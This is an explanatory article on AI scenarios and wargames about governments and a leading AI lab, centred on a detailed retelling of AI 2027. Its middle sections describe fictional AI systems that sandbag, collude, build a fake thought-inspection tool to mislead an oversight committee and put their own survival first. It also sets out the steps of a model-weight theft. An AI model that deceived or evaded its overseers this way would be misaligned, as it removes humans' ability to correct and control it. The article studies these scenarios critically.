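# How published AI scenarios and wargames depict governments dealing with a leading AI lab

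## What AI scenarios and tabletop exercises are, and what they can show

Governments have little experience dealing with a private company whose AI could soon be decisive militarily and economically. Since 2023, several groups have tried to think through this problem in advance. Some have written scenarios, which each describe one possible course of events. Others have run tabletop exercises, in which people play the government, the company and their rivals, and must deal with the results of their moves. Both usually centre on a leading lab, the private company with the most advanced AI systems.

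The best-known scenario is AI 2027, published in 2025. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, forecasts that the US government will end up running the most advanced AI work. The tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the US military, has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

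Scenarios and tabletop exercises are both much older than AI policy. The Prussian army trained officers with a board game that simulated combat, and the US Navy used games in the 1920s and 1930s to prepare for the Pacific war, according to PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a teaching page from the Hoover Institution at Stanford. Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND in the 1960s. Shell's planners then used it to bring the company through the 1973 oil crisis in better shape than its competitors, according to *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), a study of Intelligence Rising.

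### How a scenario differs from a tabletop exercise

In a scenario, the author decides what every actor does. If the president hesitates for a month before acting against a lab, the author either thought the delay likely or needed it for the story. An author can follow events over several years and give a reason for each step, which lets readers dispute the steps one at a time. However, a scenario has no other participants who could refuse to go along with the author's plan.

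A tabletop exercise supplies such people. It is a discussion game in which participants play governments or companies and a facilitator rules on what follows. "Wargame" means the same thing when the players compete. PolicyEd lists four marks of a wargame: human players, an invented situation that absorbs them, rules that bind them, and outcomes that depend on what they do. Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on the subject, put the weight on the last of these. In his definition, which *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* quotes, the flow of events both shapes the players' decisions and responds to them. (Game designers often call the opening situation of a game its "scenario" as well, which is a different use of the word.)

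Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the tabletop exercise between the decision game and the full-scale wargame in size. A decision game takes an hour or two and often consists of a prompt and some questions, while a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Most AI exercises are tabletop exercises, small enough for one facilitator to manage.

### One turn of a game

In a hypothetical game, three teams play the US government, the leading lab and China. In one turn, the teams first bargain, make promises and pass on rumours. Each team then writes down its move without seeing the others'. The government team decides to take over the lab. The lab team decides to send a copy of its model weights to a data centre abroad. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model.) The Chinese team decides to hack the lab and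 steal the same weights.

The facilitator collects the three moves and resolves them together, deciding whether the weights leave the country before the officials arrive, whether the hackers get in, and whether anyone notices. The facilitator then announces what has become public, tells individual teams what only they would know, and describes the new state of the world, from which the next turn starts. Intelligence Rising works in much this way. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the other teams' choices, and the facilitator resolves them together. A team may keep a move secret, in which case the facilitator rules on it in private.

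Adjudication is the use of a facilitator, a rule or a dice roll to decide whether a player's action succeeds. Under rigid adjudication, as in a board game, the rules determine every result without a referee. Under free adjudication, referees use their own expertise to determine the result, and *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that in doing so they create the situation the players face next. Many games mix the two. The British Ministry of Defence warns in its *Defence wargaming handbook* (2017) that role play pushes a game strongly towards free adjudication. AI exercises consist largely of role play, so much of what happens in them depends on one person's judgement on the spot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators differed somewhat in how they resolved an attempt to nationalise a company.

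### What a government can do to a lab

The government team in the invented game went straight to a takeover. It had milder choices. Six measures recur in scenarios and exercises, and they can be ranked by how much control the lab loses:

1. A purchase contract. The government buys access to the lab's systems or pays it for particular work, as a large customer would. The lab can decline.
2. Security requirements. The government sets conditions on how the lab protects its buildings, staff, computers and model weights. The lab still chooses what to build and whom to sell it to.
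3. A joint committee. Company leaders and officials sit on one body that decides how the lab uses its most capable systems. How much this costs the lab depends on who holds the votes and whether management can overrule them.
4. A public-private partnership. State and company negotiate an arrangement in which they share resources and decisions. The state might bring money, electricity or legal protection, and the company its researchers and models.
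5. Compulsion by law. The state orders the company to do something, such as filling a government order before all others, and leaves ownership where it was. The American statute that comes up most often is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the President prioritise orders and allocate resources for national defence.
6. Nationalisation. The state takes ownership or full control of the company.

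The steps overlap in practice. A government can put security requirements in a purchase contract, which the lab accepts to make the sale, or in a law that the lab must follow. A partnership can only loosely be called negotiated if the company signed it under threat of seizure.

Sources also use the same labels differently, which affects any count of how often an outcome occurs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say in one passage that they use "nationalisation" for both public-private partnerships and complete takeovers, but elsewhere in the same paper they distinguish between the two. A reader who missed the wider definition would think that players seized companies more often than they did.

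### Who decided the outcome

If the government takes over the lab in an exercise or scenario, readers need to know what led to the takeover before treating it as evidence. In an exercise, the players may have chosen it, or a rule or a facilitator's ruling may have produced it. In a scenario, the author may simply have written it.

The invented game shows how much the measures that teams attempt can differ from the measures that succeed. Suppose most government measures succeed on a roll of four or more on an ordinary die, a one-in-two chance. The designers expect Congress and the courts to resist a takeover, so they require a second roll of four or more for nationalisation, which lowers its chance to one in four. If the government teams attempt a partnership 20 times and nationalisation 20 times over 40 games, on average 10 partnerships and 5 nationalisations will succeed.

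A count of the game's results would show governments entering partnerships twice as often as they seized labs, even though the players had no preference between the two. The whole difference comes from the second die roll required for a takeover. The rule can also affect what players attempt. Once they learn that takeovers usually fail, they may stop trying them, and their choices will then also reflect the designers' opinion of Congress. Intelligence Rising has a real rule of this sort, under which an American attempt at nationalisation must pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company.

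Such a rule may be sensible, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the game, from law and political history, and replaying the game adds none. An author's decision in a scenario needs the same outside support and is only as credible as the reasons given for it. A player's choice, by contrast, is a small observation of how a person behaved with a certain brief, certain information and little time. Even then, the opening situation may have partly determined the choice, for instance if the game begins with a lab that has already hidden a dangerous system from the authorities.

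### What exercises are good for

What a game can show depends on its purpose. Elizabeth Bartels, a designer of national security games, divided policy games into four types in a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The right-hand column applies her types to governments dealing with a leading AI lab.

| Type | Purpose | With a leading lab |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Draw out how experts think a problem works and may develop | Officials and lab staff play through a takeover and explain what they expect at each step |
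| Alternative conditions | Compare decisions under differing circumstances | Several groups face the same crisis, half of them with a close foreign rival and half without |
| Innovation | Find options outside current practice | Players look for arrangements between a contract and a seizure |
| Evaluation | Judge players' actions against a set standard | Officials carry out an existing emergency plan while observers mark where they depart from it |

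Only the second type supports a claim about cause and effect, and it needs many runs in which the designers change one thing and hold the rest steady. A single session with an open question gives looser results. Bartels told sponsors in a 2016 War on the Rocks article, *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while narrow ones tend to produce hypotheses. Many games have no research purpose. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching exercise, and its designers drew their findings from it afterwards.

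The case for exercises is that people notice problems and options once they have to act. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, valued games as a way to "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances". Lytwyn's *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* quotes the phrase from a 1987 paper. Players may find that nobody is in charge of one step in a plan that looked sound on paper. A player may also think of an option that the designers missed, and one such case is enough to prove that the option exists. Exercises can also reveal conflicts between roles, since the person playing the lab's chief executive has reasons to withhold information that the person playing the national security adviser needs. Defenders of games writing in Lawfare, an outlet on national security law, add that researchers control what players experience and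 can design a game around the question they care about. PolicyEd sees the main value in learning why players chose as they did, which requires somebody to record their reasons as well as their moves.

Some evidence suggests that games find real gaps. Dougherty recalls in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* that American officials and experts held several pandemic exercises in the years before COVID-19, and that these anticipated many of the policy obstacles the government later met. But the exercises did little to guide the response. *Wargaming for Catastrophe*, an essay in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, offers a partial explanation: emergency professionals learn the lessons, but senior leaders seldom play, and in a real disaster politics takes over from the people who rehearsed. The same difficulty applies to seizing an AI company, because a president and a few advisers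 would make that decision.

### Why they do not yield probabilities

In *Adjudication*, published in the Naval War College Review, Stephen Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual methods of adjudication break down on novel problems, where nobody has much experience or data. He partly blames the belief that adjudicators are impartial, when on such problems they are, in his view, the dominant players. A confrontation between a state and a lab with a decisive lead fits his description closely, because the facilitator has few precedents on which to base rulings. He also objects to games whose main product is the players' decisions, a point on which he disagrees with PolicyEd. This objection is stronger against reports that list only what players did than against those that also record their reasons, which let a reader judge whether a real official would share them.

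The players and the type of game can matter as much as who adjudicates it. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both used games to study nuclear crises. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). A count of launches in either division's games would have reflected the division at least as much as nuclear war. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) examined how a game's structure affects decisions and whether violence escalates in games as it does in real crises. That same year, Schelling and two colleagues debated the merits of crisis games in a series of internal drafts. One of the colleagues, Robert Levine, republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still open, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

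Organisations can also misuse games, which persuade people, especially those who took part. PolicyEd notes that organisations have changed the rules to get the result they wanted and leaked results that suited them.

How often something happens in a game is a poor guide to how likely it is in the world. If players nationalise the lab in 6 games out of 10, that does not mean the real chance of nationalisation is 60 per cent, because the players are not a sample of presidents, and the facilitator and the dice also affect the result. Games are no better at forecasting the technology. Bartels wrote in War on the Rocks in 2017 that nobody should expect a game to predict credibly how a new weapon will perform. In an AI exercise, the power of the lab's system is likewise an assumption the designers made, not a result of the game.

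Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Every step can be defensible even though the scenario as a whole will probably not occur. Such a scenario can still be worth reading for its account of how one event could lead to another.

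The probability of events in a scenario has to be estimated by another method, such as forecasting, and researchers have begun to combine the two. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman) combines scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasting, in which many people estimate probabilities for well-defined questions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that intelligence analysts use forecasts alongside their scenarios. To apply this to a leading AI lab, researchers could take an event from a scenario, such as the first use of compulsory powers against an AI company, define it precisely, set a date, and ask forecasters how likely it is to happen by then.

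## AI 2027: from defence contract to joint committee

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to 2030. OpenBrain is the leading lab, 3 to 9 months ahead of its American competitors. Its main foreign rival is a Chinese company, DeepCent. The US government starts as one of OpenBrain's customers and ends up sharing control of its most powerful systems, though it never seizes the company.

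Five authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the forecasts into a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story does not show which episodes came from players in the exercises, so readers have to treat each one as an author's decision.

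In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, which was written first, OpenBrain presses on with a dangerous system and humanity dies. The "slowdown" ending was added later, from the same starting point, to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

### The contract and the nationalisation memo

The Pentagon gets involved first, in late 2026, when it begins buying directly from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Its own procurement process slows the work. (In the current web edition, the Pentagon is "scaling up" these purchases, which implies that it had already made some.) The purchases use an Other Transaction Authority contract, which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules, and the Pentagon gives it a high-priority rating. Three later steps towards control, in February, May and October 2027, all come through this contract.

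China moves faster than the United States. In mid-2026 its leader sets out to nationalise Chinese AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. The state builds the collective a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. By August 2027 the collective uses almost all of China's compute (the processing power used to train and run AI).

In January 2027 OpenBrain is training Agent-2, a system that can triple the pace of the company's research on AI algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the system secret, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that about 250 people know its full abilities, not counting Chinese spies. Of these, 200 work for OpenBrain and 50 for the government, including 15 at the White House and 10 at the Pentagon. Only 5 come from the US AI Safety Institute, the official body for testing AI. At OpenBrain, 140 people work on making the systems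 more capable and 10 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the AI Safety Institute in February, because its leaders believe that only the executive branch could still stop them, and that officials might find out anyway and resent the secrecy. The officials care most about Agent-2's ability to hack. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

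At this point someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call the idea premature. A staff member writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The President defers to his advisers, technology industry leaders who tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for adding security requirements to the Pentagon contract.

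The refusal thus depends on who advises the President. AI 2027 does not show him weighing the cost of a takeover, his legal powers or the votes in Congress. A president advised by more generals and fewer technology executives might answer the same memo differently.

### How China steals Agent-2

The new security requirements come too late. Chinese intelligence has planned to take OpenBrain's model weights since mid-2026 but expects to get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its defences. Its leaders have therefore had to choose between stealing Agent-1 at once and waiting for something better. When they learn how capable Agent-2 is, they give the order. *AI 2027* describes the operation in steps:

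1. An insider with administrator rights, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the attackers access to servers that run Agent-2.
2. The attackers exploit a side channel, meaning information that leaks from the way a chip physically works, to extract the encryption keys that protect the weights.
3. They wait for a routine update, or start one, and copy the weights from about 25 servers. Each server gives up about 4 per cent of a file of roughly 3 terabytes. By holding each server below about 1 gigabyte a second, they avoid a large spike in traffic, and each piece still leaves the building within a couple of minutes.
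4. They send the pieces to China by several routes and decrypt them there.

The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. An older OpenBrain system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company alerts the White House. Russia attempts the same theft but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. AI 2027 supports the episode with a separate security forecast.

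After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

The theft has a lasting effect on the debate within the US government. DeepCent is still short of chips and by August is progressing at only half OpenBrain's speed, but the stolen model has brought it close to OpenBrain. From then on, people who want to continue at full speed can answer that China is two months behind.

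### Clearances, wiretaps and the DPA plan

Under the Pentagon contract, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models must have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly in May. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and staff who sympathise with AI safety concerns lose their roles or jobs, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. The measure misses one spy, who keeps passing research secrets to Beijing, and removes some of the people most likely to warn officials about a dangerous system.

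OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment. Britain therefore learns nothing about the company's best systems, which OpenBrain uses internally.

In July OpenBrain's competitors, who know they are losing, ask for regulation that would slow it down, but the President sides with OpenBrain. The company then releases a smaller version of its newest system, Agent-3, to the public, although outside evaluators have had it for only a week. One evaluator retrains it on public data and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing a biological weapon.

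By August the White House accepts that AI systems now do most AI research. It tightens export controls on chips, orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last spy. AI 2027 mentions no legal basis for the wiretaps. The President also asks whether the systems are on America's side. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, and the story shows no official checking this.

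The White House also prepares in case America's lead shrinks. Under one plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with DeepCent's 10 per cent. AI 2027 cites no provision of the Act that would allow such a transfer.

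Other plans cover physical attacks on Chinese data centres, an emergency shutdown system in case an AI escapes control, and an arms control treaty. Most officials would rather extend the American lead than negotiate, and China approaches US diplomats without success.

### How the committee comes about

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers wrote down. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks and could rarely distinguish an honest answer from one that only looked honest.

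The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Copies of it get better at some alignment tasks when OpenBrain adds random noise to them, which suggests that the unaltered system has been holding back on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover during work that gives no reason for them. The safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because each sign could have an innocent explanation and DeepCent is close behind.

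In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and alignment staff. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and several countries, including China and Russia, call for a pause. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses and a private company whose aims may differ from the country's.

The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea after intense protests by the company's employees. They then tell the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

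Because a contract needs the consent of both sides, OpenBrain agrees to be supervised, and does so just after its staff have shown that they can protect their chief executive. AI 2027 gives the committee no basis in statute and Congress no seat on it.

The committee must first decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4 internally, and everyone who briefs the committee works for the company. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are passing in weeks and that everything now depends on a system that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or quickly negotiates a treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise: extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at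 nearly full speed.

Both endings begin with a 6–4 vote, which implies ten voting members if nobody abstains. AI 2027 does not say how many of the ten are officials or who voted which way. If each side had five seats, a majority of six would need at least one official and one company member. Readers therefore cannot tell from the vote whether AI 2027 assumes officials would be more cautious than managers.

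### The race ending: a committee that sees what it is shown

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the document that sets out how its systems should behave and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's position rather than follow the company's rules.

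By November the committee learns about Agent-5 almost entirely through channels that Agent-5 can influence. Older systems still monitor it, but Agent-2, which does most of the monitoring, is far too weak for the job, and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, its successor. Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Human staff can read the code but no longer understand it. Agent-5 has also built a fake tool for inspecting its thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test, then falsely shows that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

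Agent-5 also has the company's emails and internal messages, and can work out from them what evidence would make the committee stop and what would earn more trust. It keeps the damaging evidence from appearing and supplies the reassuring kind. Nothing has visibly gone wrong since the October vote, so the members think they made the right choice. The committee is jubilant at the chance to beat China, and OpenBrain lets Agent-5 run infrastructure, develop products, lobby and do defence research on its own.

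The committee's members never see a reason to use the powers they already have, so more government seats or a veto would not have helped. They would have needed information from people and tools outside Agent-5's reach, before Agent-5 was running the company's systems. After that, even an outside inspector would have been given the same false readings.

In the same month, China offers a pause. DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The General Secretary fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. The committee that the government set up to oversee OpenBrain plays no part in this decision, the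 most important one about the company's future.

Agent-5 gradually becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. In 2029, after an arms race, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one. The old systems proposed the replacement, and it serves their goals. In mid-2030 the new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

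### The slowdown ending: outside researchers and a merged project

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, prompted by public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain first locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so they can communicate only through messages in English, which weaker systems can read and check for lies.

OpenBrain next brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers take isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its past research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict each other. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the internal workings of AI systems and was hiding the method so that it could shape its successor.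 OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

The replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so the staff can see any plotting in its written reasoning. Because of this safer design, Safer-1 multiplies the pace of AI research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

To make up for this, the President merges the American projects in November. He negotiates with the other companies, whose leaders accept what AI 2027 calls soft nationalisation in return for a place in the project. He then uses the DPA to shut down the five nearest competitors' advanced AI work and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This brings OpenBrain's share of world compute to the planned 50 per cent. American companies hold 70 per cent, but the other 20 per cent is too scattered, insecure or important for other uses to be included.

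The merger turns the committee into a much more powerful body. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Several rules define its powers:

- Any change to the document that governs the AI systems' behaviour needs the approval of the full committee.
- The systems must put the committee's formal orders above those of individual project leaders.
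- They must not help anyone change the goals of future systems without approval.
- Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the systems.

The last rule exists because some of the people involved fantasise about taking over the world. An executive or a president could train the systems to be secretly loyal to him and wait until the army and the government depended on them. Nobody tries, because some have scruples, others fear that their allies would betray them, and the new systems' readable reasoning makes such a loyalty hard to hide.

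The 2028 election tests the arrangement, because the Vice President is running and Safer-3, a later system, could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee gives both parties equal access to it, partly on principle and partly because a member might expose any favouritism. When voters ask who controls the AI systems, the Vice President describes the committee as a group of experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress in charge. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he goes on to win the election. Voters are also far from fully informed, since the government has released a version of its superhuman system with secret instructions to make the public feel better about AI.

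### Two approaches to China

The slowdown lasts only a few months. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, which far exceeds the best humans in every field. AI systems wrote most of the case for its safety. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and the project goes on.

Even in this ending, where the United States is cautious, it does not choose a pause with China. In December 2027 China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if that does not happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but neither side trusts the other to comply, and they reach no agreement. In February 2028 the President consults the committee, rejects a compromise and decides to try to win outright.

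The two countries do not reach an agreement until July, when their AI systems negotiate one. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray its government. Safer-4 secures most of the resources in space for America, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. A public treaty hides this bargain. It requires both countries to replace their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI system, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. Safer-4 reports everything truthfully to the White House, while the Chinese leaders hear only the public version. In 2030, protests and a bloodless coup planned by the AI systems end Communist Party rule.

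| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote, October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Who checks the AI systems | Company staff and older AI systems | Several dozen outside researchers join the staff |
| Other American labs | The President does not use the DPA plan | Five merge into OpenBrain under the DPA |
| China's wish for a slowdown | The President refuses, because America is ahead | Talks stall over trust |
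| Final deal | Two misaligned systems deceive both governments | An American system tells its government the truth, and China's does not |

In both endings, the United States declines a pause while humans still conduct the diplomacy, and AI systems later design the treaty. The outcome depends on whether the American system is honest with the people it works for. The slowdown ending therefore only weakly supports the idea that a more careful committee would lead to a negotiated pause. It better supports giving outside researchers early access to a suspect system.

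### What the authors doubt

Kokotajlo and colleagues annotate several of the government's moves. They say they are "not at all confident" that the Pentagon would use this kind of contract, and that they chose it to make the story specific. The contract's exact form matters little, except that it gives the committee a weak legal basis.

In another note, AI 2027 says Congress and the courts do not stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The last reason no longer applies to Congress once the memo reaches the newspapers in October. Slowness remains plausible when the systems make a year's progress in a week. But a court can suspend a government order within days if somebody asks it to, and AI 2027's own comments on the DPA suggest that the possibility of a legal challenge matters. It says the August plan would be "a huge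 political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted. The November merger works because they do not sue and they accept token payments for their compute.

The merger under the Defense Production Act (DPA) in AI 2027 is closer to a partnership backed by statute than to a seizure. It depends on five companies giving up valuable property without a fight, each in exchange for seats in a project led by a competitor. AI 2027 explains that the companies' leaders agree because they want to keep some power and distrust OpenBrain's safety record. Shareholders, who do not appear in the story, might see the bargain differently.

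AI 2027 also calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4. Without the safety team's findings there would be no memo to leak and no committee, at least not in October. The report describes its forecasts after 2026 as much less certain than its earlier ones, because AI systems then start to speed up AI research and the trends it relied on no longer give much guidance.

*AI 2027* recommends neither ending. It prefers the slowdown vote to the race vote, but does not endorse many of the choices that follow the slowdown vote. The AI Futures Project later proposed a different aim, which was to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to a July 2026 proposal reported in Axios' *First look* (2026).

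### Objections to the politics

The critic SE Gyges objects that the plot favours OpenAI and the United States. According to the review, reposted with comments as *se gyges response to ai 2027*, the story erases every competitor except OpenAI and treats American AI as the only AI that might ever be aligned, which makes safety and an American victory the same cause. Gyges argues that if this message was unintended, the main plot should not have been an arms race with a Chinese company.

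In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors lobby against it in July and join the committee in one ending. The portrayal of OpenBrain does little to promote any real company. OpenBrain gives the President false assurances about its systems, and in the race ending its Agent-5 helps design the system that kills almost everyone. The scenario's treatment of China is more open to criticism. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, which AI 2027 attributes to China's smaller pool of alignment expertise and its fear of falling behind. These are reasons to think China would probably fail, but AI 2027 has no ending in which China stops first or solves the problem. In the hopeful ending, Communist Party rule collapses and a world government forms under American control, which would give a Chinese official little reason to support a treaty.

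The slowdown ending also faces a practical objection. Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity when the committee decides to lock Agent-4's shared memory, so it would probably notice engineers planning, writing and testing the change. A defender can answer that Agent-4 is much better at AI research than at office politics, or that the committee could decide in private and act before Agent-4 reacts. The second answer leaves open how the engineers would prepare in secret. If the objection holds, the slowdown ending becomes less likely and the race ending is unaffected. AI Futures Project's own rival-labs scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), branches off from the slowdown ending when Agent-4 is shut down. It also drops the assumption of one dominant American lab, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

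If the plan succeeds, between 10 and 20 people, none of them chosen by voters for that task, control AI systems that can out-argue and outfight everyone else. AI 2027 acknowledges this problem and borrows C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for people who can shape all later generations as they please. In the race ending the AI systems take that role, and AI 2027 says the Oversight Committee takes it in the slowdown ending. The committee's members discuss whether the rules should balance everybody's interests or only those of Americans, and whether anyone should limit the committee itself, but they mostly avoid these questions because they have more urgent work.

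### What the graded predictions can test

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which they updated in July. Even if every prediction for 2025 were correct, that would be little evidence for the scenario's depiction of government, because the chapters for that year barely mention it. Their predictions cover AI agents' performance on tests of computer use and coding, OpenBrain's compute, and the cost of training its models. OpenBrain deals with the government only once in these chapters, when it assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests.

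AI 2027 also shows events happening earlier than its authors' median estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the story follows roughly the most likely single timing, while their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later. In July 2025 the authors moved their median for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers a further year and a half later. Such a delay could change the story's politics, since its President is nearing the end of his term and a later crisis would fall to his successor.

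The first dated prediction about the US government in AI 2027 is the Pentagon's purchasing in late 2026. It is also the least speculative, because it requires only that the Pentagon buy more from a company that wants to sell. The nationalisation memo, the committee and the DPA merger all come in 2027.

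## Variations on AI 2027: a tabletop exercise, rival labs and European scenarios

In AI 2027, the government faces one lab, OpenBrain, with a lead of several months, and the authors decide what every official does. Other work changes these premises. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, players make the decisions. A scenario the project published at the start of 2026 puts two American competitors a month behind OpenBrain. Scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, vary the speed of progress and the number of developers. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a scenario showing how it thinks the US government should act, in which several companies develop AI under joint American and Chinese rules.

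### The AI Futures tabletop exercise

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon game with about a dozen people. One played the US President and another his chief of staff. A single player represented the AI safety community, and Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. A member of the AI 2027 team ran the game. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, with the AI growing more capable at the pace AI 2027 forecasts.

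The organisers therefore set the speed of progress in advance, and a dice roll determined the AI's values. Adler rolled a character that was not evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity. With a different roll, the same government decisions could lead to the opposite result, so the outcome of a game is a poor guide to whether the government acted well.

Another participant has described two games that varied the governments. In the first, the brief made the American executive far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. The Americans proposed an international agreement to pause. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it for fear of opposing the Americans. The pause went ahead, and the humans won easily. In the second game, the brief gave those qualities to China's government,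 which considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The labs, Europe and the other players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

China lost because it had little to bargain with. The United States had far more compute, and neither Washington nor the leading lab worried enough about an AI takeover to stop. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, leaving little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and harder.

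The labs' safety tests in that game missed the AI's desire for power because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. During a power struggle inside an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions, because the AI partly obeyed those instructions. A government that formally takes over a lab would face the same problem, since the AI may go on working for the old management until the government's own people control the computers.

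The facilitator has a lot of influence over these results. One player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, said an AI Futures game takes more than six hours and wished that rulings depended less on the facilitator's quick judgements. Another commenter asked Kokotajlo to publish the rules. Sentient Futures, a group that works on AI and animals, ran the exercise once unchanged before adapting it into a three-hour game about animal welfare.

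The project had run about 25 games by April 2025, but published first-hand accounts cover only a handful. A confidentiality rule prevented the participant who described the two China and America games from revealing who else played, so readers cannot tell whether the "President" had ever worked in government. The closest thing to a count of outcomes is Kokotajlo's remark, published by the AI Futures Project with its rival-labs scenario, that months of geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty happen "quite often" in the exercises.

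If he is right, players are more willing to make a deal than the government in AI 2027, which rejects or fails to reach one while humans conduct the talks. The players may just be more worried about AI than real officials are. They also face a weaker opponent. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably think of better plans than his. A reader of AI 2027 suggested that Agent-4 could plant a hidden way back into the company's network or let itself be stolen by a competitor, and Kokotajlo replied that no AI player had tried either. An order to shut down the AI is therefore likely to work better in the game than against a real superintelligence.

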